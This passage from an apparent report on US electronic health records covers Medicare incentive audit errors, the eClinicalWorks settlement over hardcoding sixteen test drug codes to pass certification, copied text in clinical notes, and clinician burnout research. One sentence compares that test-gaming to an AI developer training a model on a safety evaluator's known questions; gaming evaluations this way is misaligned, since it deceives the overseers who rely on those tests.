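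Fourteen of the 100 had received money they were not entitled to, $291,222 in all, or an average of $2,912 per clinician in the sample. Multiplying that average by 250,470 clinicians gives the published estimate of $729 million, or 12% of the total. Because the sample had only 14 failures, the 90% confidence interval is wide, from $402 million to $1,056 million.

Twelve of the 14 failed because they could not produce documents. Six had no security risk assessment, four had no copy of the patient list, and three had no data on patient visits (one clinician lacked more than one of these). Of the other two, one had reported 90 days of visits when the rules required a full year. The other saw fewer than 20% of his patients at a place with certified software, when the minimum was half.

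The $729 million therefore mostly reflects missing proof of compliance. A doctor who printed the patient list in 2012 and threw it away counts as a failure, as does one who never made a list. But a doctor who kept reports from a dashboard that counted wrongly would probably have passed, unless the inspectors recounted the visits. The true rate of non-compliance could be higher or lower than 12%.

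The inspectors blamed CMS for only minimally checking documents. CMS replied that it already targeted its audits at the riskiest claims. The inspectors said these audits were missing the kind of error they had found, and still recommended also checking a random sample. Hospitals appeared to do much better. A later audit, HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Made an Estimated $93.6 Million in Incorrect Medicare Electronic Health Record*, put the errors at less than 1% of $10.8 billion. However, a hospital's payment also depended on figures from its accounts, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

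### eClinicalWorks and the sixteen drugs

Doctors' attestations relied on an earlier one by the vendor, which declared that its product met ONC's certification criteria. An accredited laboratory then tested the product using standard scripts that listed each step, and vendors could read the scripts beforehand.

One criterion required each electronic prescription to carry a code from RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a separate entry for every drug, form and dose. The shared code lets the pharmacy's software identify the drug the doctor prescribed. The test script for this criterion used sixteen drugs.

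eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company whose website claimed more than 850,000 users, had not built RxNorm into its prescribing function. According to the Justice Department, its staff read the script, identified the sixteen drugs and typed those sixteen codes directly into the software. The laboratory asked for the sixteen, the software produced them, and the product received its certificate in July 2013. In May 2015 the certification body tested it again as part of its monitoring of products already on the market. It used the same script with the same sixteen drugs, and the software passed again.

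Doctors who bought the product had no RxNorm codes in their prescriptions until about August 2016. The software sent other identifiers instead. Some were wrong, and a business partner warned the company in 2014 and 2015 that the code and the drug description did not always match. The complaint lists other faults:

- The audit log recorded some changes to imaging orders as new orders and missed some deletions.
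- Some orders for scans did not appear on the screens where doctors might look for them.
- If a doctor adjusted the strength of a drug for a particular patient, the software could stop checking it for interactions.
- At times the software displayed information from more than one patient at once.

Doctors could not have seen most of this, and the product's federal certification gave them reason to believe it worked. By November 2016, 39,480 clinicians and other providers who used the product had attested to meaningful use.

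Brendan Delaney, a software technician, brought the problems to light. KFF Health News recounts that New York City hired him in 2010 to help introduce the software at the Rikers Island jail. There he noticed that patients' medication lists showed discontinued drugs as current and omitted some prescribed ones. In an interview with Siwicki in *eClinicalWorks whistleblower*, Delaney said city officials were indifferent to his reports. In May 2015, the month of the second test, he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep a share of any money recovered.

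The government took over the case and settled it in 2017. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* gives the terms. The company and three of its founders were jointly liable for $154.92 million, a developer paid $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million. The settlement also covered allegations that the company paid customers to recommend its product. No court ruled on any of the allegations. For five years the company had to pay for an independent overseer of its software quality, tell customers promptly about safety problems, and let them move their data to a competitor without charge.

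The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), regarded some of the allegations as hyper-technical and noted that vendors take the test under controlled conditions. This view has some merit, since prescriptions did reach pharmacies and, according to the government's own complaint, other vendors also sent wrong identifiers. But typing in the sixteen test answers is hard to call a technical slip, because their only use was to pass the test.

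A second group of whistleblowers, three computer specialists from Georgia, sued the company in 2018 over security flaws in a newer version of its software. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia described the overseer's findings in a 2025 order, *Permenter v. eClinicalWorks LLC*. In its first assessment, on 12 December 2017, the overseer could not confirm that the product met the certification requirements in real use. The company had a team for certification, but the overseer thought the team's task was "passing the certification-testing process and little else". The new version received its certificate sixteen days after the assessment.

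The overseer's reports became harsher. In January 2021 it called the software unsafe. It also found that a problem the company had reported as affecting 1.6% of customers affected about 93%, and soon afterwards it found that company staff had handed over falsified reports. The company accused members of the overseer's team of ethnic bias and asked the inspector general to dismiss the overseer. When the inspector general refused, the company reached a confidential settlement with the overseer that replaced key members of the team, including its leader. The new leader testified to having no training in software security. According to the whistleblowers, the later reports were much milder.

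The court was deciding whether the case should go to trial, so it read the evidence in the whistleblowers' favour. eClinicalWorks denied the allegations. The case settled mid-trial in July 2026, on confidential terms. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Law firms fined $2M over widespread, long-running cover-up in Georgia case* (2026) reports that the judge then ordered the company's two law firms to pay $2 million for hiding evidence.

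Other vendors have settled similar claims. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million* announces a settlement with Greenway Health, and NextGen Healthcare agreed in 2023 to pay $31 million over allegations that it had misrepresented what its software could do. KFF Health News' *Botched Operation* describes a suit in which former employees alleged that a hospital chain had collected subsidies while covering up dangerous software flaws at more than 120 hospitals. These cases don't show what share of certified products fell short, and nobody has tested a random sample in ordinary use.

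### What the government dropped

In October 2015 CMS replaced the menus with a single set of objectives. It also removed measures that it considered redundant or "topped out", meaning that nearly everyone already met them. These included smoking status, vital signs, patient lists and the visit summary. CMS wanted to reduce the work of reporting and to concentrate on the exchange of records. It could not tell from the attestations whether a measure that everybody passed had changed practice or was too easy.

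By then, Congress had voted to fold the Medicare program for clinicians into a broader scheme, the Merit-based Incentive Payment System. It scores clinicians on quality, cost, improvement activities and the use of certified software to exchange information. Software use makes up 25 to 30% of the score. Medicare pays clinicians less if they score below 75 points and more if they score above that. Clinicians still attest to using certified software.

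Certification also became less demanding. Under the edition of the criteria that eClinicalWorks' newer version had to meet, ONC let developers declare that they satisfied certain requirements instead of passing a laboratory test. ONC wanted to save developers work and leave more time for testing the exchange of records. The court in Georgia noted that the certification body must accept such declarations. ONC later expanded the same certification program with a rule on disclosing how predictive AI tools work.

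Hardly any of these changes made it easier to check whether a statement was true. The government reduced the burden by requiring people to report fewer things, and it relied more on their word for the rest.

### Compliance on paper

ONC had good reasons to publish its test scripts, since vendors then knew what to build and every laboratory gave the same test. The weakness was using the same sixteen drugs every time. ONC could have published the procedure and had the laboratory pick drugs at random from the full RxNorm vocabulary on the day of the test. The easiest way to pass would then have been to install the vocabulary. An AI developer who knows exactly which questions a safety evaluator will ask can take the same shortcut by training a model on those questions.

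The parties to certification also had reasons to want a product to pass. The vendor needed the certificate to sell its product, and the doctor needed it to collect up to $18,000 in the first year. The laboratory's customer was the vendor. People judged CMS and ONC's program by adoption. A nurse or technician who saw the wrong drug on a patient's list had no part in certification, and what Delaney knew came to the government's attention only through a lawsuit that carried the prospect of a large reward.

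Requirements were much harder to fake when someone outside the practice depended on the result. If a prescription does not arrive, the pharmacist cannot fill it and the patient calls the same day, so doctors who reported sending 40% of their prescriptions electronically would have had trouble inventing the figure. For three years, however, prescriptions without the RxNorm drug code did not stop anyone's work, because pharmacies could fill most orders using the other identifiers.

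## Copied and templated text in clinical notes

Note bloat comes largely from text that clinicians copy or templates insert. Researchers have measured the repetition on a large scale, but they know much less about how often it harms patients.

### Why clinicians copy

Text enters a note in one of four ways. The clinician types or dictates it, a template inserts a standard passage such as the findings of a normal examination, the software imports data such as blood test results, or the clinician copies from an earlier document. The most extensive form of copying is copy-forward, which starts a new note with the full text of a previous one.

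*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) traces copying to an assumption carried over from paper charts, that every visit or hospital day needs a new document and every author writes a separate one. When a patient is in hospital with heart failure, the history, the allergies and most of the plan are the same on day six as on day five. But the new note has to make sense on its own, because the night doctor may open only that one and the insurer may review only that day's claim. The doctor can retype everything, which takes time and introduces mistakes, or copy yesterday's note and change the few lines that differ.

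Paper charts needed less repetition. A whole chart could fit in one envelope, so doctors could write as little as a symptom, a diagnosis and a treatment, knowing that a colleague would find the earlier details there. *Nurses’ Experience With Health Information Technology* describes how nurses had to repeat more when they moved from paper to electronic records. On paper, nurses on 12-hour shifts could reassess a patient and write "unchanged from previous assessment". The electronic system required a complete assessment every eight hours because its developers had assumed eight-hour shifts. Many nurses then asked for a copy function.

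Most doctors want to keep copy and paste despite its risks. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), a review of research up to January 2015, cites a large survey in which 82% of physicians thought copying should continue, although 25% thought it made mistakes in patient care more likely. In interviews for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, published in December 2025, clinicians attributed copying to pressure to see more patients, and one trainee called it "the only way to function".

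### How much of the text is repeated

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) measured 2.7 million notes on office visits in 46 specialties at an academic medical centre in Oregon. The median note grew 60%, from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. The researchers could compare about a million notes with the same author's previous note on the same patient. The median share of words that appeared in the same order in both notes rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

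Multiplying these medians gives a rough breakdown of the extra 241 words. Repeated text almost doubled, from about 190 words to about 380, while new text grew from about 210 words to 265. Readers therefore had to look for the new text among almost twice as much repeated text.

In 2018 clinicians typed 29% of the words in these notes. Templates and automatic imports supplied 56%, and copying, which critics usually complain about, supplied 15%. Newer staff also wrote longer notes. The researchers' model predicts that a clinician who joined in 2018 would write notes about 26% longer than a similar colleague who joined in 2005. The researchers could not explain the difference, but doctors who trained among long notes may have learned to write them.

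Steinkamp and colleagues studied a broader set of notes. They collected all 104 million notes that doctors, nurses, therapists and front-desk staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. Their program checked every run of ten consecutive words and marked it as a duplicate if the same ten words had already appeared earlier in that note or in any previous note on that patient, whoever wrote it. By this test, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. Of the duplicate text, 54% repeated the same author's earlier writing, and the rest repeated other people's.

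The duplicate share in these notes rose from 33% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but part of that rise may come from the method. The collection begins in January 2015, so a note from that spring had few earlier notes to match, while a note from 2020 could have up to six years of them. The hospitals also replaced their inpatient software during the period. The Oregon researchers compared each note only with the one before it, which mostly avoids the problem of a growing pool of earlier notes, and found a much slower rise of about one percentage point a year. The Pennsylvania total is sound, but the rise it shows over time is probably too steep.

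The third large measurement, *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017), was by researchers in San Francisco. They used an Epic feature that logs the source of every character in a signed note, and examined 23,630 hospital notes by 460 medical students, residents and hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatients). Healthcare IT News reports in *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows* that 18% of the text was typed, 46% copied and 36% imported, with template text counted as imported. Residents typed about 12% of their notes, hospitalists 14% and students 16%. Hospitalists, the most experienced of these groups, wrote the shortest notes.

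These studies define repetition differently, so the same passage can count as old in one and new in another:

| Text in today's note | Oregon | Pennsylvania | San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plan that the author copied from their own last note | Repeated | Duplicate | Copied |
| A paragraph copied for the first time from a colleague's note | New | Duplicate | Copied |
| The normal examination that a template inserts at every visit | Repeated | Duplicate | Imported |
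| An old finding that the author retypes in different words | New | New | Typed |

Estimates from smaller studies vary far more. Among the studies Tsou and colleagues reviewed, one found copied material in 10.8% of outpatient notes and another in 82% of residents' intensive care notes. One study looked for 40 identical words in a row, another for notes with at least 20% copied text, and some gave no definition. The reported share of "copied notes" therefore means little without the definition used.

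Copying has continued to grow among trainees. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined 60,127 daily notes from a medical intensive care unit in Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, and the typed share fell from 18% to 9%. Residents typed a smaller share of each note on days when they had more notes to write. Senior doctors' notes were far shorter, and their copied share did not change. The data end before AI tools that draft notes became common. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a 2026 study of emergency departments, found less copied-forward text in AI-drafted notes but did not check their accuracy.

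### How one wrong line survives

This invented example follows the pattern of a real case. "PE" is a common abbreviation for both physical examination and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

- In March 2019 a nurse types "PE 2/19" into the box for a man's past history, meaning that he had a physical examination in February.
- In June his family doctor copies the last note forward. "PE 2/19" now stands between "hypertension" and "appendix removed", and nothing near it mentions an examination.
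- In 2020 a surgeon pastes the history into a new note and spells out the abbreviations. The line becomes "pulmonary embolism, February 2019".
- In 2021 the man arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctor there sees a previous clot in several notes by different authors and orders a CT scan.
- The scan is clear, and the man says that he has never had a clot. The doctor types this into the emergency note. At the next routine visit the family doctor copies forward the last clinic note, and the line returns.

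A reader who finds the same error in five notes may take it as five confirmations, while the correction appears in only one note. Steinkamp and colleagues point out that an error can become impossible to correct because there are too many copies, and clinicians have no way to mark a statement as wrong. Their program would also have missed the surgeon's version, because it finds only identical text.

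*EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* (Dean, 2018) retells a real case in which doctors ordered an unnecessary scan to look for a "recurrence" of a clot that the patient had never had. In another case, a man's record listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years because someone had copied in his wife's history. *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, published on PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety site, reports that a doctor noticed the error only because the man was moving away and had asked for his records.

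### Errors are common, but proof of harm is thin

In a study by Grattan and colleagues, one reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes that residents wrote in 2022 with orders, drug charts, test results and scan reports from the previous 24 hours. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). One note contained copied text about a patient's oxygen reading improving and staff stopping a heart drug, although the reading had since worsened and staff had restarted the drug.

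The 86% probably overstates the effect of copying. Of the errors, 61% were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but that was missing from the plan. The reviewer could not see the typed and templated text, and the typed text may have included some of the missing information. The reviewer did not check typed text in the same way, so the study does not show that typing would have been more accurate. Only out-of-date statements, which made up 11% of the errors, became more common as the copied share rose, and that correlation was weak (0.22). On the other hand, the reviewer could not check parts of the notes that had no other evidence in the record, such as what the patient had said that day, and will have missed errors there. The researchers did not study whether any error affected treatment.

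Tsou and colleagues found only two studies that linked copying to patients' outcomes. One searched 212,165 primary care visits in a year at two medical centres and found 190 diagnostic errors that had led to unplanned further care within 14 days. The practitioner had copied from earlier notes in 14 of these cases (7.4%), and copying mistakes had contributed to the error in five of the 14, or 2.6% of all the errors. Dean's essay attributes more than 35% of all the errors to copying, but that is the five cases as a share of the 14. Five is a small number, though the search could find only mistakes that soon brought the patient back.

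The other study was about diet and exercise advice for people with diabetes. Patients reached their blood sugar targets sooner when their records contained more separately written notes of this advice, but copied notes had no effect. A copied note may mean that the doctor gave no advice that day. If so, the harm came from the lack of advice, which the copied note only hid.

The remaining evidence is individual cases, some of them serious. A chemotherapy patient who had once had a lung clot was admitted to hospital for dehydration. The admission note included a plan to give heparin, which prevents clots, but nobody ordered it. Doctors copied the plan into their notes for five days, presumably believing that the patient was getting the drug. Shortly after going home, the patient developed a clot in the lung.

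PSNet describes a motorcyclist whose doctors entered the same examination findings in his notes on days 5 to 10 of his hospital stay, including the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 9 a nurse recorded that he could not move his legs. A scan on day 13 found a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord, and the paralysis was still almost complete six months later. Copying was not the only failure. An earlier scan had shown a little blood or fluid near the cord, and no progress note mentioned it. PSNet's commentary says the nurse may also have told the wrong team, or not told the doctors at all.

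Cases like these show that copying can contribute to serious harm, but not how often it does. Safety staff rarely report such harm. Hospitals and clinicians reported 12 copying incidents to one American safety organisation between 2013 and 2015, and none involved serious harm. Copied text usually causes harm only when several people fail to check it, and investigators can then easily attribute the outcome to something else.

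Patients also lose confidence in records that are plainly wrong. One comatose patient's notes had read "postoperative day 2" for five and a half weeks, so a doctor began a conversation with the family by mentioning recent surgery. The mistake permanently damaged the family's trust. In interviews for *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (2025), patients worried about having to correct their own stories, and two residents thought copying also spread stigmatising descriptions.

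### Repeated text or scattered text

Steinkamp and colleagues argue that even if copying causes errors, stopping it could make records worse by causing what they call information scatter. If a doctor cannot copy the reason for starting a drug three years ago into newer notes, it stays in one old note among hundreds, where the next doctor may never find it.

They measured scatter by counting how many notes a reader must open to find 500 words of new text. A telephone note contains 42 new words on average, so the reader needs about 12, while an admission note contains 798, so one is enough. Telephone notes repeat little but scatter information widely, whereas daily progress notes repeat a great deal but keep most of the important information in one place. Most kinds of note did badly on either repetition or scatter, but few did badly on both. Operation reports did well on both because each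 describes a single event at length and nobody has to update it.

The argument is plausible, but the measurements support it less than they seem to, because they compare different kinds of notes rather than the same hospital with and without copying. The scatter score would also miss the harm that the researchers predict. If a hospital deleted all the repeated text from its progress notes, a doctor who opened only the latest note would lose the history, but the score would stay the same because each note would contain as many new words as before. So the case against a ban rests mainly on how doctors use notes and on the example of telephone notes, where each entry holds only new information.

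### What hospitals have tried

From July 2016, the software at a military hospital in Taipei would not save a progress note that was more than 70% similar to earlier documents. Cheng, Wu and colleagues report in *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* that the prevalence of copied text fell from 35.7% before the limit to 23.7% afterwards. It fell for about a year, rose for three months and then fluctuated. The share of discharge summaries that staff completed within three days fell from 93.7% in the six months before the limit to 87.6% in May 2017, but later recovered.

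Readmissions for the same disease within 14 days fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. The researchers present this as a sign of better care, but the timing suggests another cause. In the first 11 months, when copying fell most, readmissions dropped only to 2.7%. They then fell to 0.9% over the following months, while copying fell by less than four more percentage points. The hospital was still extending its electronic records in 2017, and the study had no comparison hospital. Deaths and length of stay did not change. The experiment shows that a hospital can force a reduction in copying. There was no sign of the harm that Steinkamp and colleagues feared, though nobody measured how easily doctors found older information.

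Marking copied text is a less restrictive approach. Tsou and colleagues recommended that software make copied material easy to identify and show where it came from. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, went further and barred staff from reusing free text without giving the original author, date and time. Epic can display the source of each character but hides it by default, and in 2018 Dean knew of very few organisations that used the feature to improve notes. Several organisations told Tsou's group that marking slowed their systems considerably, and a note in several colours or fonts can be harder to read. These accounts don't measure whether marking reduces errors.

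Some clinicians have instead moved the assessment and plan ahead of the history and findings. This saves the reader from scrolling but doesn't change the note's length or accuracy. Frayha suggests only that important information will "perhaps" be easier to find.

Shorter templates have the best evidence. Health Data Management's *Best practices, template improve EHR documentation quality* describes a trial with first-year doctors at three University of California hospitals and the University of Iowa. The doctors received guidelines for writing good notes, along with a template that limited automatic text. Their notes scored higher for quality, had about 25% fewer lines and were ready 1.3 hours earlier in the day. The trial was not randomised, and the doctors received the guidelines and the template together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Frayha cites a similar project with medical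 students, whose notes were 35% shorter than a control group's and took less time to write.

These results seem to conflict with the Oregon studies, in which more templated text was associated with longer notes. The difference lies in the templates. Ordinary ones import whole medication lists and blocks of test results, while these left gaps for the doctor to fill. Someone has to decide what to leave out of a template. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, a 2026 study that observed surgical teams, describes a surgeon who built the department's templates to meet every billing rule and so had no reason to leave anything out.

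Johns Hopkins Howard County General Hospital combined a template with limited copying. According to the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Reducing Copy and Paste in Progress Notes*, its daily note carries forward only the assessment and plan, prompts the doctor to edit them, and leaves the patient's account and the findings blank. This would have prevented the repeated "moves all extremities". But in the intensive care study, 86% of the errors in copied text were in the assessment and plan, the part this template carries forward. Catching those errors therefore depends mostly on the prompt to edit, which a busy doctor can ignore.

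Steinkamp and colleagues propose removing the need to copy by having staff share and edit one document about the patient, while the software keeps every earlier version. Once a surgeon corrected "pulmonary embolism", the error would no longer appear in the current text. Several hospitals have tried such systems, but few use them widely. Two of the three researchers list company affiliations, so they may not be neutral about new software. Tsou and colleagues note that staff could delete or overwrite each other's material, and that two people may need to edit at once.

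A shared document also makes it harder to see what a doctor knew when making a decision. If the diagnosis changes in June, someone reading about a treatment decision from March has to open the March version to understand it. An AI developer could likewise avoid copying the risk assessment from version to version by editing one technical file in place, but after an incident an inspector would need the file as it stood on the day of release.

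## Clinicians' time and burnout

Copying and templates let doctors write long notes quickly, but American doctors still spend much of the working day, and part of the evening, using electronic health records. Estimates range from about three to six hours a day, partly because researchers count different things as record work.

### Where the hours go

In Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues' *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), observers followed 57 doctors in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and orthopaedics for a total of 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of the office day face to face with patients and 49% on the EHR and other desk work. These figures are the source of the common claim that doctors do two hours of paperwork for every hour with a patient, but the 49% also includes reading the record and checking test results. The 21 doctors who also kept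 diaries reported one to two more hours of work each night.

Observation is labor-intensive, so later researchers turned to the logs that EHR software keeps automatically. In *Tethered to the EHR*, Arndt, Beasley and colleagues (2017) used three years of logs for 142 family doctors in one Wisconsin health system. They sorted each action into one of 15 tasks and stopped counting time after 90 seconds without activity. To check the method, a medical student watched 14 of the doctors for 63 hours, and these observations matched the logs well. By this count, a full-time doctor spent 355 minutes a day in the software.

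| Task | Minutes a day | Of which after hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing notes | 84 | 20 |
| Ordering tests, drugs and referrals | 43 | 8 |
| Assigning billing codes | 14 | 4 |
| Logging in and administration | 16 | 4 |
| Reading and updating the chart | 114 | 28 |
| Inbox (messages, test results, refills) | 84 | 22 |
| Total | 355 | 86 |

Writing notes took 84 minutes, less than a quarter of the six hours. Nearly a third was spent mostly reading the chart, which is what a record is for. Billing codes took only 14 minutes, but the logs do not separate out note-writing time spent on text that only a payer wanted. The six hours therefore measure software use, and documentation burden is an unknown part of them.

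The figures for a full-time doctor are also partly estimated. Only 40 of the 142 doctors worked full-time or nearly so, and the researchers scaled up the others' figures. They assumed a ten-hour clinic day, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and added the 86 minutes to get a workday of 11.4 hours. If some doctors cut their hours because they were slow at record work, the scaling overstates the load on a typical full-time doctor.

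The largest recent study found a much lower figure. Li, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity*, analysed 218,610 outpatient physicians in 413 organisations that use Epic. These physicians spent 199 minutes in the software on days with appointments, or about 25 minutes per visit. The sample covers many specialties, and a day with only a morning clinic counts as a full day, so the lower figure does not show that the work has shrunk since 2016. The data end in April 2022.

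*More tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) followed the same 141 primary care doctors over time and found that they spent 28 more minutes in the software for every eight hours of appointments in 2022–23 than in 2019–20. Berg (2025) summarises the AMA's 2024 survey of nearly 18,000 physicians in *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home*. The average working week fell from 59 hours to 57.8, but the share of doctors who spent more than eight hours a week on the EHR outside normal hours rose from 20.9% to 22.5%. The survey figures are the doctors' own estimates.

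### Paper took time too

None of these figures shows how long the same work would take on paper. The AMIA symposium report accepts that documentation burden existed long before the software. The best direct comparison is *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)*, a 2025 British study in which observers followed resident doctors for four hours each. Doctors on paper records spent 37% of that time on tasks that were away from patients and did not need a doctor, compared with 44% for doctors on electronic records. That is about 90 minutes against 106, so most of this work was also present with paper records. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the researchers found no significant difference between two competing EHR products.

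*Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a 2020 review, describes a trial in which clinicians reported less mental workload on ward rounds with electronic records than with paper ones. It also lists places where the software added work, usually because staff had to enter the same information into two systems.

### What burnout surveys measure

Most research on burnout in doctors uses the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire about how often a person has certain feelings, from never (0 points) to every day (6 points). Nine questions cover emotional exhaustion and five cover depersonalisation (feeling detached from patients or treating them as objects). As National Elf Service's *Turn on, tune in, burnout* explains, researchers count a doctor as burned out if either score is high. The usual thresholds are 27 out of 54 for exhaustion and 10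 out of 30 for depersonalisation. A doctor who has each of the five feelings of detachment once a month reaches the depersonalisation threshold. The burnout rate therefore includes both doctors who are close to quitting and doctors who are coping fairly well, and being counted as burned out is not a medical diagnosis.

Two survey series track burnout among American doctors. *Changes in Burnout and Satisfaction With Work-Life Integration in Physicians* (Shanafelt, West and colleagues, 2025) reports on a national survey repeated since 2011. The AMA surveys doctors in health systems that choose to take part, and *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* (Berg, 2026) gives its newest result.

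| Year | National survey | AMA survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 45.5% | |
| 2014 | 54.4% | |
| 2017 | 43.9% | |
| 2020 | 38.2% | |
| 2021 | 62.8% | |
| 2022 | | 53.0% |
| 2023 | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| 2024 | | 43.2% |
| 2025 | | 41.9% |

About two in five American doctors report burnout, and the rate has fallen since the pandemic. The AMA's figures may understate burnout nationally, because 34 of the 106 organisations in the 2025 survey had won its award for looking after their doctors. A doctors' lobby group, however, reports from its own survey that burnout is rising as corporations employ more doctors (Hughes, 2026, *Doctors say they feel pressured to prioritize corporate interests over patients*). In the 2023 national survey, doctors' odds of burnout were 1.82 times those of other American workers.

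### Clerical work, clumsy software and burnout

Shanafelt, Dyrbye and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Clerical Burden and Characteristics of the Electronic Environment*, surveyed more than 6,000 doctors in 2014. After adjustment for age, sex, specialty, type of practice and hours worked, doctors who ordered drugs and tests by computer had 1.29 times the odds of burnout of those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.48). If half of the doctors without computerised ordering were burned out, that ratio would imply about 56% among those with it. After adjustment for computerised ordering, EHR use had no separate association with burnout.

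That result doesn't fit well with the idea that long notes wear doctors out. Doctors used to place orders by telling a nurse or ticking a paper form, and the software shifted the typing to them. The federal incentive program contributed to this, since one of its Stage 1 objectives required doctors to enter drug orders through the software for a share of their patients.

The quality of the software matters as well. Melnick, Dyrbye and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout*, asked 870 doctors to rate their EHR on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. The average was 45.9, in the bottom 9% of products that researchers have tested this way. MDedge reports scores of 57 for Microsoft Excel and 93 for Google search. Each extra point was associated with 3% lower odds of burnout, after adjustment for hours, specialty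 and other factors. At that rate, the odds are about half as high for a rating 22 points higher, which is roughly the gap between an average rating and a fairly good one. The association is strong, but only 17% of the doctors invited to the main survey completed it.

### Does record work cause burnout?

Nearly all of this evidence is cross-sectional, meaning researchers questioned each doctor once. Exhausted doctors may work more slowly and judge their software more harshly, so burnout could lower the ratings as well as result from bad software. The Mayo Clinic called for further studies of whether the associations were causal when it announced the 2016 results, in a release Medical Xpress carried as *Electronic medical practice environment can lead to physician burnout* (2016). Melnick's group gave the same warning about its own findings, according to The Hospitalist.

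The timing only partly supports the causal claim. Burnout rose nine points between 2011 and 2014, while doctors were buying systems to collect the federal payments. It then fell 16 points by 2020, although doctors still had the software and their notes were getting longer. The peak in 2021 and the later fall fit the pandemic much better than any change in record-keeping. The new visit-level rules also arrived in 2021, but they barely changed the time doctors spent on notes.

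*Team and Electronic Health Record Features and Burnout Among Family Physicians* gives a closer test of whether work at home is the main cause of burnout. Between 2017 and 2023, the share of family doctors who considered their EHR time at home appropriate rose from 53% to 59%, yet burnout went from 38% to 40%, with no significant trend. The share who rated their team as efficient also dropped, from 66% to 62%, which may have offset a reduction in burnout.

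*Association of Electronic Health Record Design and Use Factors With Clinician Stress* (2019) surveyed 282 clinicians about the software and their other working conditions. Problems with EHR design and use explained about 7% of the variation in burnout and 12.5% of the variation in stress. All working conditions together, including the EHR, explained 58% of the variation in stress, and office atmosphere and control over workload mattered a great deal. This is one survey at three institutions, but it is among the few to compare the software with other possible causes.

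Messages from patients are one of those rival explanations. In Arndt and colleagues' 2017 study, doctors spent as much time on their inboxes as on writing notes. Between 2013 and 2016, the number of office visits in that health system stayed the same, but patients' contacts through the online portal rose by 62%, and most doctors had set aside no time to answer them. Staffing is another. When the AMA asked doctors in 2025 about the sources of their stress, they named poor EHR systems, but also too few staff, too many administrative tasks and doubts about their leaders. About one in nine mentioned pay, according to Berg's *Best way to improve physician well-being?*.

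Doctors under the same federal rules also fare differently depending on where they work. Hughes (2026), in *Mental health gap widens between employed and independent physicians*, reports that employed doctors have worse well-being than independent ones, and that workload and administrative burden drive the distress. In the Veterans Health Administration, 56.5% of primary care doctors and 27.9% of surgeons reported burnout in 2023, according to *Burnout Trends Among US Health Care Workers*. Both groups have the same employer, but primary care involves more record work, which could help explain the gap, as could many other factors.

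Few studies have followed clinicians over time. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* tracked 71 specialists in Alberta from the launch of a new EHR in 2019 until 2022. Time in the software outside scheduled hours rose over the period, so inexperience with the system does not fully explain the after-hours work. But the pandemic began soon after the launch, the study had no comparison hospital, and it measured time rather than burnout. Lou and colleagues (2022), whose study is included in the review *Measuring Documentation Burden in Healthcare* (Wang, West and Vaa Stelling, 2024), surveyed trainee doctors monthly. Burnout scores were higher in months with more time in the software, but also in months with more patients, and the two effects are hard to separate. Trials that give an AI scribe to only some doctors come closer to a real experiment.

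Working in electronic health records is probably one of several causes of clinician burnout. The evidence that clumsy software and computerised ordering contribute is stronger than the evidence that long notes do. Nobody has estimated how much of the burnout comes from federal rules.

### The cost of reporting on quality

Some record work serves people outside the practice. Medicare and private insurers ask practices to report quality measures, such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood sugar is under control. Lawrence Casalino and colleagues surveyed nearly 400 practices and reported in 2016 that doctors and staff spent 15.1 hours per doctor per week on this reporting. Doctors did 2.6 of those hours, and nurses, assistants and clerks did most of the rest. The researchers estimated the annual cost at about $40,000 per doctor and $15.4 billion across the four types of practice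 they covered (primary care, cardiology, orthopaedics and multispecialty).

Most of that time went to entering information into the record solely so that the practice could report it. Insurers each used their own measures, so a practice might record the same care in several forms. Only 27% of the practices thought the measures represented the quality of care even moderately well, and a similar share used their scores to decide what to improve. The payers received the data, but the people who entered it gained little from it. The practices estimated the hours themselves, and those that resented the work may have been more willing to answer the survey. The figures also leave out any benefit to patients, who may gain from better diabetes care even if their doctor never looks at the score.

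### Four parts of the burden

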